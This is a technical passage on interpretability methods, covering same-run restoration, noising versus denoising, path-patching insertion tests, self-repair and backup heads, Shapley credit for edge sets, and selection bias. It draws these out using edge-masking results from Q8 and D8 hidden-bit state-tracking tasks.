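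If a network runs without randomness, putting back the value that masking removed always restores the output of the intact edited run. That run outputs F(u, c), where u is everything the model has computed by the time it reaches the masked edge, c is the value the edge delivered, and F is the rest of the computation. Masking replaces c with some other value c′, so the output becomes F(u, c′). Masking can't change u, because the model computed u before reaching the edge. Putting c back therefore gives F(u, c) again.

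The argument also applies to several edges in different layers, such as the D8 route through layers 19, 22, 23 and 25. Masking the layer-19 edge changes the input to layer 22, but restoring that edge undoes the change. Layer 22 then receives its original input, so restoring its own edge gives its original output. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

The published numbers are what this argument predicts. Restored CUS equals baseline CUS on all ten D8 splits. Each split has 400 items, and a single changed answer would move CUS by 0.005, so the equal scores mean there was no net change on any split. Masking the off-target control edges, a real intervention, moved CUS by 0.005 to 0.035 on every split.

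The argument holds whatever c contains. Suppose that masking some edge disrupts its layer so badly that the model answers at random, although the edge never carried the hidden bit. CUS would fall from 0.595 to about zero, and restoring the edge would bring it back to 0.595. An edge that did carry the bit would produce the same numbers. Same-run restoration therefore can't rule out nonspecific damage, although Shih and colleagues list this as the explanation that restoration rules out. Any route whose removal lowers CUS will meet their 70% recovery requirement. The evidence against nonspecific damage has to come from the matched controls and from the model's behaviour without the edit.

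Same-run restoration is still a useful test of the software, although passing it provides no evidence about the edge. Recovery will usually be incomplete if the code recorded the value at the wrong layer or position, left a second mask on, or let randomness into the forward pass.

Restoring only part of what masking changed could be more informative. In the earlier worked example, a head gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the values 1, 0 and −1, and masking the first edge lowered its result from 0.5 to −0.25. If a researcher adds back only that edge's contribution, 0.6 × 1, and leaves the other weights at their increased values, the result is 0.35. The remaining 0.15 of the damage came from moving attention to other tokens. Shih and colleagues' description could also fit this version, but exact recovery on every split is hard to explain unless they restored everything.

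### A clean value in a corrupted run

Causal tracing can fail because the restored activation enters a run where most other activations are still wrong. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* measures its success as

recovery = 100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

where P is the probability of the model's original answer. A score of 0 means that restoration achieved nothing, and 100 means that it undid all the damage.

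When Meng and colleagues restored the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name, the recovery on this scale was about 47%. The recovery could have been close to zero, so this result is evidence about that vector.

In causal tracing, some restorations are guaranteed to succeed. Meng and colleagues point out that restoring the final-layer vector at the last token must bring back the original scores, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. More generally, restoring any set of values that together determine the output gives full recovery. A high recovery score is therefore less surprising for a component near the end of the network than for an earlier one.

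The result also depends on how the run was corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for the patch to restore. They recommend avoiding the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for the version with noise and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. They call the general method denoising and the reverse, patching corrupted activations into a clean run, noising.

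### Why removal and restoration rank components differently

Noising and denoising differ in the same way as omit and keep tests on an adapter: noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why the results can disagree. Let A and B be two components, with 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one:

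| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removal starts in the top row, and corrupting A moves down one row. The AND output falls to 0 but the OR output stays at 1, so removal finds the inputs to an AND gate and misses the inputs to an OR gate. Restoration starts in the bottom row, and making A clean moves up one row. The AND output stays at 0 but the OR output rises to 1, so restoration finds the inputs to an OR gate and misses the inputs to an AND gate.

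The two methods can even produce reversed rankings in the same network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a toy network that adds the output of an AND gate to the output of an OR gate. It outputs 2 when every input is clean and 0 when every input is corrupted:

| Component | Change when removed from the clean run | Change when restored in the corrupted run |
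|---|---|---|
| Either input to the AND gate | −1 | 0 |
| Either input to the OR gate | 0 | +1 |

Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small on a task that requires identifying who received something. They searched for important edges once by removal and once by restoration. They labelled an edge AND if only the removal search kept it, OR if only the restoration search did, and ADDER if both did. They then compared removing one edge with removing two that led into the same component. For AND edges, removing two changed the predictions about as much as removing one. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one, as expected if each contributes separately.

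The small effect of removing a single OR edge partly follows from the labelling, since the removal search had already excluded those edges. Comparing the removal of one edge with the removal of two gives more independent evidence. The gates also fit earlier findings about the model's attention heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

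OR gates also explain why automated searches can give different circuits on different runs. A search that removes edges one at a time can discard either input to an OR gate but must then keep the other, so which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits of 1,000 edges, and found that circuits from different random seeds varied by about 22 more edges when they used removal alone than when they combined it with restoration.

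Real components rarely act as perfect logic gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup for an ablated component compensated for only about 70% of the loss, so researchers could still detect the original component by removing it.

As with patching between models, restoring one component can also restore the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head or either word alone isn't enough to produce "Prize".

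### Inserting only the edge's edited content

A stronger test for Q8 would put the edge's content from the edited run into the unedited run and see whether the answer changes. This is the swap that corresponds to Pearl's indirect effect, and it would go as follows:

1. Run the prompt with the edit at layer 12. In layer 22, record the key and value at the hidden-bit token.
2. Run the same prompt without the edit.
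3. When the readout attends to the hidden-bit token in layer 22, give it the recorded key and value. Leave every other connection alone, and let the later layers run normally.
4. Check whether the next hidden bit follows from the edited state or the original one.

This is a simple case of path patching, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each connection its own copy of its input so they can change one copy without affecting the others. An attention edge lies within one layer, so no other head can come between its two ends, and we don't need to freeze intermediate heads the way *Interpretability in the Wild* does.

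If the edge is sufficient, CUS should rise to about 0.595 from about −0.96, its value when random patches left the model following the original state. Nonspecific damage couldn't produce this rise. A damaged model might guess or always choose the same letter, but neither would bring CUS far above zero on balanced items. The model needs information about the edit to choose the edited state's answer consistently, and in this test that information can come only through the edge.

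A recovery percentage would be misleading here. On a scale from −0.96 to 0.595, a CUS of zero counts as 62% recovery, even though the model is only guessing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with the logit difference, a common measure of how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that makes the model less certain of everything looks like an improvement. The insertion test should therefore require both a large rise in CUS and a final value well above zero.

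The masking results make it likely, but don't guarantee, that the insertion test will succeed. Suppose the response needs the edited value from the layer-22 edge and from at least one of two other edges. Masking the layer-22 edge would abolish the response, and masking just one of the others would do nothing, much as in the Q8 scan. But inserting the layer-22 content alone would fail, because neither of the other edges would carry the edited value. Of the two tests, only insertion can distinguish this arrangement from one in which a single edge is sufficient.

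Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a stricter test of sufficiency, which keeps the original input only on the paths included in a hypothesis and gives all other paths input from different text. They applied it to a two-layer model in which certain heads continue repeated passages, so that after "Nathan" has appeared once, the model completes a later "N" with "athan". A simple hypothesis about which inputs these heads use explained 28.2% of the behaviour, where 0% would be no better than assuming that the heads didn't matter. The paths in that hypothesis therefore contributed to the behaviour but were far from sufficient for it. Adding more paths raised the figure to 48.6%.

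### Repair in one prompt and transfer to another

The insertion test keeps the text the same, while a harder test moves a component's activation into a prompt with a different request. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) compared the harder test with restoration in three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). The prompts covered 25 items for each of five kinds of computation (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times).

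Quirke first zeroed attention heads at every token position and looked for those whose removal did more damage on one kind of prompt than on the others. Linear probes on the selected heads classified the kind of prompt with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93. Quirke then restored each zeroed head's recorded output at only the prompt's positions or only the answer's positions.

This procedure can fail, and it shows at which stage a head matters. In Qwen, restoring the main arithmetic head over the prompt recovered 2% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer recovered 100%. The head therefore matters while the model produces the answer, not while it processes the question. The two percentages need not add up to 100%. For Qwen's five clock-time heads, they were 72% over the prompt and 48% over the answer, so some of the damage could be repaired at either stage.

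For the transfer test, Quirke took a head's activation from a source prompt and put it into the model's run on a target prompt that asked for the opposite computation, such as the smallest of the same four numbers instead of the largest. If the head carried a reusable instruction, the target's answer should shift towards the source's. One control used a source prompt with the same computation as the target, and another used a source with the same answer but a different computation. A third put the target's own activation back, which should change nothing, for the same reason that same-run restoration must succeed.

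Eight of the heads and head sets that Quirke highlights recovered most of the damage when restored over the prompt. None transferred cleanly. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the source's answer, in natural-log units:

| Model and task | Component | Recovery | Change in source answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
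| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Controls moved similarly |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five heads | 0.83 | +0.088 | Controls moved similarly |

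Some of the recovery figures are slightly high because at least five of the eight come from restoring only the second half of the prompt, which worked best for those components. Restoring L8H11 (head 11 in layer 8) over the whole prompt recovered 0.895 instead of 0.949. This doesn't change the overall pattern.

The clock-time case shows why the controls matter. Zeroing Qwen's five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. L0H0 was the most selective of the five. Moving its activation from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 (about 3.4 times the probability). But an activation from another prompt with the same computation as the target raised the log-probability of the source's answer even more, by 1.338 (about 3.8 times). Without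 this control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. L0H0 evidently carried a lot of information about its prompt, but the experiment gives no evidence that it specifically carried the choice between adding and subtracting.

### What the failed transfers leave open

A transfer can fail even if the head carries the instruction. The target prompt still contains the word "before" or "after", and other heads can use it. If their effect outweighs that of the changed head, the answer stays the same. The test therefore needs positive controls, cases where a transferable state is known to exist and the method should detect it.

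Quirke tried two controls. The first used a function vector, an average activation taken from worked examples of a task, which can make a model perform that task in a new prompt. Adding one when Qwen's prompt didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the same vector left the success rate at zero. This control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can override one already in the prompt, which the head transfers had to do.

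For the other control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10, using three random seeds. All three models learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact form at the token that named it. In that model, adding the difference between the average activations for the two operations raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best control of the same size reached 0.33. This shows that an override can work, but the evidence comes from one small model and from editing the residual stream rather than an attention head's output.

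Neither control matches the main experiment, so Quirke doesn't conclude that the heads lack a transferable state. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the results for individual heads lack complete confidence intervals. The results do establish that a head can fail this transfer test even when the head matters, it contains readable information, and restoring its removed value repairs the damage.

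An extension to two-step sums gave a firmer negative result. Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated (a + b) × c from (a − b) × c, and added it while the model was answering. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials when switching from addition to subtraction, and in 0 of 32 for the reverse, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 10.9% for each. A second form, (a ± b) + c, gave the same result. In the multiplication problems, however, the intervention strongly affected the output for only one of the two switches, so the zero for the other is weaker evidence. Quirke also had no positive control at the layer tested.

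In the state-tracking study, the conflicting-continuation control already tests transfer at the edited token, because it showed that the model can usually compute from a hidden bit taken from another trace. The equivalent test of the layer-22 edge would take the key and value from another trace with the opposite hidden bit and give them only to the readout. If the next bit followed the inserted value across different moves and visible coordinates, the edge would be carrying a reusable hidden bit. If the edge worked only with content from the same trace, it could still be sufficient there, but what it carries would depend on the rest of that trace.

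## When does the effect belong to a set of components?

When Shih and colleagues masked edges one at a time in the D8 task, no single edge removed more than about 24% of CUS, but masking four together removed more than two thirds. One of the four edges has very little effect when masked alone but a large effect once the other three are masked, so ranking edges individually is a poor guide to how the set works.

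D8 uses the same letters and visible coordinates as Q8, but its rule comes from the symmetries of a square. Q and W keep or flip the hidden bit as they do in Q8, while T and Z always keep it. Order still matters, since from 00|0, T then Q leads to 11|1, but Q then T leads to 11|0.

### Cutting four edges in turn

Three of the edges run from the current hidden-bit token to the readout, in layers 22, 23 and 25. The other runs from the next-move token to the readout in layer 19. On one split, Shih and colleagues masked them cumulatively:

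| Edges masked | CUS | 95% interval | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | – | – |
| Layer 22 | 0.625 | 0.550 to 0.700 | 24.2% |
| Layers 22 and 19 | 0.575 | 0.495 to 0.655 | 30.3% |
| Layers 22, 19 and 25 | 0.555 | 0.470 to 0.635 | 32.7% |
| Layers 22, 19, 25 and 23 | 0.265 | 0.170 to 0.360 | 67.9% |

More than half of the total reduction (0.290 of 0.560) comes with the last edge. This table alone can't tell us whether the layer-23 edge is especially important or whether any edge would have done as much in last place. The team therefore also masked each edge alone, and measured how much it added to the damage when the other three were already masked (its leave-one-out drop). These figures are averages over eight other splits:

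| Edge | CUS removed alone | Leave-one-out drop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, next move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four together | 0.532 | – |

When each edge is masked alone, the layer-23 edge has the smallest effect of the four and the layer-19 edge has the second largest. These two edges swap ranks when each is masked last.

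### Edges that stand in for each other

Subtracting each leave-one-out drop from 0.532 gives the effect of masking the other three edges, which we can compare with the sum of their separate effects:

| Layers masked | CUS removed | Sum of the three separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 23, 25 | 0.511 | 0.359 |
| 22, 23, 19 | 0.493 | 0.394 |
| 22, 25, 19 | 0.274 | 0.403 |
| 23, 25, 19 | 0.186 | 0.260 |

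Both trios that contain layers 22 and 23 do more damage than expected from the separate effects, and both trios that contain only one of them do less. The extra damage evidently comes from losing those two edges together. Either edge can probably carry enough of the hidden bit to the readout when the other is missing, like the inputs to an OR gate.

The move edge behaves more like an input to an AND gate. Once the readout has lost the hidden bit, information about the next move doesn't help it, so cutting the move edge as well has almost no further effect. The layer-25 edge shows the same pattern more weakly.

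Losing the move edge also need not lower CUS as much. In D8, a model that had the hidden bit but not the move could repeat the bit. It would be correct after every T and Z and after half of the Qs and Ws, which gives an R of 0.75 and a CUS of 0.5. Losing the move entirely therefore need not lower CUS by more than about 0.28 from its average baseline of 0.776, and losing the layer-19 edge alone lowers it by 0.113.

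Shih and colleagues call the route "partly synergistic" because masking all four edges removes 0.532, more than the 0.472 that the separate effects add up to. The word can mislead, since a synergy between removals usually means that the components are redundant in ordinary operation. The gap of 0.060 is also a poor guide to how much the edges interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of removing a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For two components, the term is

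I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

where E is the effect of removing the components in brackets. For larger subsets, it is whatever the smaller ones leave unexplained. Four edges have 11 such terms (six pairs, four trios and the full set). In D8 they add up to only 0.060 because large positive and negative terms cancel.

Shih and colleagues don't report the effect of masking only layers 22 and 23, which is the most informative of these measurements. The four edges have 15 non-empty subsets, and the averages over the eight splits cover nine of them: the singles, the trios and the full set. If masking more edges never reduces the damage, masking the pair must remove between 0.212 and 0.493. A figure near the top of that range would mean that masking these two edges has nearly the same effect as masking all four.

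The pattern could also arise because CUS counts only the model's top answer, which can make two edges look like substitutes when their contributions simply add up. Suppose the expected bit leads by 3 units of log-probability and each edge adds 2 units to that lead, whether or not the other is cut. Cutting one edge leaves a lead of 1, so the answer changes only when both are cut and the expected bit falls 1 unit behind. Measuring log-probabilities instead of top answers would show whether the effects add up.

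### Dividing the credit

In the cumulative test, the layer-23 edge gets credit for 0.290 of CUS because it came last. If it had come first, it would probably have got about 0.07. The Shapley value, from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging an edge's contribution over every possible order. With n edges, the value for edge i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [E(S with i) − E(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other edges and s is the number of edges in S. With four edges, this is the average of four numbers: the extra CUS that the edge removes, on average, when it is cut first, second, third and last. The values always add up to the joint effect of 0.532. The separate effects fall short of that total, at 0.472, and the leave-one-out drops overshoot it, at 0.664.

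The published figures give the contributions in first and last place, but those in second and third place depend on the six missing pairs. We therefore can't calculate the Shapley values exactly, although we can put limits on them if we again assume that cutting more edges never reduces the damage:

| Edge | Possible Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.12 to 0.17 |
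| Layer 19, next move | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.03 to 0.09 |

Under that assumption, layer 22 comes first and layer 23 second, whatever the missing pairs turn out to be. But the assumption can fail. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit that identifies who received something reduced the model's preference for the right name by 4.7, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68.

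Even exact Shapley values cannot distinguish two edges that each carry half of an effect from two edges that can each carry all of it. Computing them exactly also quickly becomes impractical, because 32 edges already have more than four billion subsets. For large sets of components, researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### How unusual is the route?

To check whether masking any four edges would do this much damage, Shih and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of four from the 32 edges in their scan. The median set removed 0.055 of CUS, and the 95th percentile was 0.254. The route removed 0.532, which placed it at the 99.6th percentile.

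There are 35,960 ways to choose four edges from 32, so the 99.6th percentile implies that roughly 140 sets do at least as much damage as the route. That estimate rests on about four sampled sets, and the sample is compatible with anything from 40 to 370. (Shih and colleagues mention only one random set that beat the route, but a single such set would have put the route at the 99.9th percentile.) The route is therefore unusually damaging but far from unique. Many of the sets that beat it may well include the layer-22 and layer-23 edges with different companions.

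The median is a weak baseline, because 57% of all possible sets contain none of the route's four edges. A stricter comparison used only random sets that, like the route, had three hidden-bit edges and one move edge. The median rose to 0.093 and the 95th percentile to 0.336, and the route was at the 99.0th percentile. If the scan covered 16 edges of each kind, there are 8,960 such sets, and about 90 of them would do at least as much damage as the route.

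The most damaging random set lowered CUS by 1.022, which is more than the whole baseline. CUS would have fallen from about 0.78 to about −0.25, meaning the model followed the original state on roughly 62% of items. Guessing would give a CUS near zero, so information about the original bit must still have reached the readout. One possible source is the hidden-bit token in layers 0 to 11, where the readout can still pick up the original value because the edit takes effect only at layer 12.

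That set may be a better candidate than the published route for carrying the edited value, because removing it did more than stop the model from following the edit. But Shih and colleagues report no matched controls for it, and luck probably contributed to the highest of 1,000 scores.

### Self-repair

The layer-22 and layer-23 edges could both deliver the hidden bit all the time, or the layer-23 edge could deliver more of it when the layer-22 edge has delivered nothing. The second case would be self-repair.

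*Interpretability in the Wild* reported the first case in 2022. After the team removed the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy the right name to its output, other heads took over the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the damage with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds directly to the predicted token's score.

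In most layers, ablation did less damage than the lost direct effect, even though it can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that token was ablated. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

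The GPT-2 team had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so the effect must have some other cause, at least in that model.

McGrath and colleagues use an equation to show why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the tested component's contribution, normally u, and f is the response of later components. If f = −x, later components always cancel x, and y is 0 with or without it. If f is 0 when x = u but becomes u when x is removed, y is always u. Ablating x changes nothing in either case, so the result doesn't show whether x is useless, as in the first case, or fully replaced by later components when removed, as in the second.

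Self-repair also affects individual heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the correct token's score after an ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied from token to token, from almost none to enough that the model did better without the head.

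Part of the repair happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before making its prediction. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, although they warn that the figure is rough.

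They also found individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but they differed between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

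This kind of cancellation is common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

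Layers 22 and 23 are neighbours, so some of this may be happening in D8. If layer 23 normally cancels part of what layer 22 adds, cutting the layer-22 edge would do less damage than the edge's own contribution suggests. However, the corrections were strongest in the first two thirds of each network, and these layers come later. Cancellation also wouldn't readily explain why the layer-23 edge matters nearly four times as much when the other edges are gone.

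### Searching for backups

A perfect backup can't be detected in an intact model by removing it or measuring its gradient. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup and q is 1 when the main component works and 0 when it is missing. When q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so removing it changes nothing and its gradient is also zero. A component that has nothing to do with the task would give the same results.

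Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, find such components by ablating each candidate twice. They first ablate it in the intact model, then again after removing a chosen primary set of components. The candidate's score is

size of its effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the primary set present

They measure an effect by how much it changes the scores of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considered likely. The subtraction matters because a component that is equally important in both conditions isn't a backup. The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, by the same kind of expansion that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use. The method captures that sum with about two runs per candidate, without testing every subset. Scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B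 took six minutes on one GPU.

The D8 figures allow the same subtraction, with CUS as the measure and, for each edge, the other three as the primary set. The score is +0.189 for layer 23, +0.134 for layer 22, −0.039 for layer 25 and −0.092 for layer 19. Only the two edges that seem to substitute for each other have positive scores.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-2 small heads that copy names, because earlier work had already identified three primary heads and eight backups. Removing the three primary heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then ranked the other 141 heads and measured how often a backup ranked above a head that wasn't one, where 0.5 is chance:

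| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong primary heads | 0.40 |

The last row is a matched control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team chose the 16 most similar to the real primary set in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the method's result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the score rose to 0.983 when the team held the scaling factors at their original values.

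To test whether the heads the method found do the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. These heads could still make their normal contribution but couldn't respond to the removal. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead, though the result for random heads varied widely.

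Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads in all eight other models, but they beat a stronger alternative, the model's next most relevant heads, in only five. Researchers must also know the primary set before they can use the method.

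A researcher could determine how the two D8 edges are related by masking the layer-22 edge in the edited run while holding the layer-23 edge at the output it had when nothing was masked. If the layer-23 edge normally becomes more active to compensate, CUS should fall well below its value when the layer-22 edge is masked and the layer-23 edge is free to change. If CUS stays the same, the layer-23 edge was already delivering enough, and the two edges are ordinary duplicates. Only the layer-23 edge can compensate for the other, because layer 22 finishes before layer 23 begins.

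The method could also be used to find what carries the rest of the effect. With all four edges of the route masked, average CUS is still 0.245, so some of the edited value must be getting through. Masking each of the remaining 28 edges in turn, along with those four, would take only 28 more tests and might show that an edge that seemed irrelevant in the original scan matters.

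## How much does choosing components on the reported data inflate the result?

Shih and colleagues picked the layer-22 edge in Q8 and the four-edge route in D8 because of how far CUS fell when they masked those edges. The top component's score tends to overstate its effect, because the prompts used to select it usually happen to favor it somewhat. This inflation is small in Q8 and D8. It is harder to tell how much the results depend on the choice of method, since other reasonable methods might have picked other components.

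### A strong result from random numbers

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results (*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, 2009). The usual cause is "double dipping", or using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it.

Their main example comes from brain imaging, where a scanner records activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the scanning runs to select voxels in one brain region whose activity differed significantly between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

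The same analysis gave equivalent results when the team replaced the recordings with random numbers. The team had trained and tested the classifier on different runs but selected the voxels using both sets. This selection favoured voxels where the noise in the odd runs happened to resemble the noise in the even runs, and the classifier learned that resemblance.

When the team selected voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had come entirely from double dipping. Double dipping had also exaggerated the accuracy for the kind of object, which fell to about 75% but remained significant.

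Selection can also distort results when it finds the right place. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The true difference was zero, so 5 of 100 simulations should have been significant at the 5% level, but 20 were. Voxels at the edge of the region had been selected partly because their noise under A was high.

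Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found that 57 contained at least one analysis that selected what to measure using the same data it reported, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Many of the resulting distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they don't conclude that those papers were wrong.

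Choosing attention edges or adapter components on the reported data can inflate the result, just as choosing voxels that way can in brain imaging. The simplest remedy is to choose the components on one dataset and measure their effect on another. Selection also doesn't inflate the result when the criterion is unrelated to it, as when a researcher tests an edge because an earlier paper named it.

### The best of 38 useless candidates

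How high could an edge in the Q8 scan score by luck? If the model follows the edited state on a fraction R of n items, the standard error of CUS is

2√(R(1 − R)/n)

With R = 0.7975 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.04. Suppose none of the 38 candidates had any effect and each measured reduction in CUS was noise with this standard error. The reductions would average zero, but the largest of 38 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically 2.14 standard errors above the mean. The top candidate would therefore show a reduction of about 0.085 despite having no effect.

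The runner-up in the real scan scored 0.090 on the first split and 0.110 on the second, which is not much more than chance could produce under these assumptions. The layer-22 edge scored 0.560, which is 14 standard errors.

This calculation is an illustration, because Shih and colleagues don't report the uncertainty in the difference between the masked and unmasked runs. Both runs use the same 400 items, so the difference depends only on items where masking changes the answer. Each changed answer moves CUS by 0.005. If masking a useless edge changes k answers in random directions, the standard error of the reduction is 0.005√k, so a standard error of 0.04 would require 64 changed answers. If a useless edge typically changes only 16, the standard error is 0.02, the best of 38 useless edges would show a reduction of about 0.043, and the runner-up's 0.090 would look like a real effect. The number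 of changed answers for each candidate would show which case applies.

Luck inflates a winning score substantially only if it could also have changed which candidate won. For example, if two edges had equal effects and independent errors of 0.04, the higher-scoring one would on average score 0.023 too high. The layer-22 edge led by 0.470, so it would have won on practically any sample of 400 items, and even its score on the first split should be almost free of selection bias. It scored slightly higher on the second split, at 0.575.

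The inflation grows with the number of candidates searched, but slowly. With the same standard error of 0.04, the best of 1,000 useless candidates would score about 0.13 by chance, and the best of 32,000 (roughly the number of edges in GPT-2 small) would score between 0.16 and 0.17. A search of that size could easily find a useless edge that appears to remove a quarter of the baseline CUS.

### Freezing the D8 route

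D8 had no runaway winner, so selection bias was a more serious possibility. Shih and colleagues chose the four edges using the candidate scan and two splits, then froze the set and tested it on eight new splits. They fixed the total of ten in advance and reported every one:

| Split | Used for | CUS, intact edited run | CUS, route masked | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selection | 0.825 | 0.265 | 67.9% |
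| 1 | Selection | 0.790 | 0.225 | 71.5% |
| 2 | Measurement | 0.780 | 0.230 | 70.5% |
| 3 | Measurement | 0.725 | 0.230 | 68.3% |
| 4 | Measurement | 0.775 | 0.245 | 68.4% |
| 5 | Measurement | 0.795 | 0.235 | 70.4% |
| 6 | Measurement | 0.795 | 0.270 | 66.0% |
| 7 | Measurement | 0.785 | 0.210 | 73.3% |
| 8 | Measurement | 0.780 | 0.290 | 62.8% |
| 9 | Measurement | 0.775 | 0.250 | 67.7% |

The average reduction was 69.7% on the selection splits and 68.4% on the held-out ones. With the route masked, CUS averaged 0.245 in both groups. The percentages differ slightly because the baseline was higher on the selection splits, and the choice of edges can't affect the baseline.

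Shih and colleagues conclude that selection did not inflate the estimate, which is a little stronger than the comparison supports. Individual splits differ by about three percentage points, and with only two selection splits, the 1.3-point gap has a margin of error of more than five points. The held-out figure of 68.4% is reliable without this comparison because it comes from data not used to choose the edges, so it is the best number to quote for this route.

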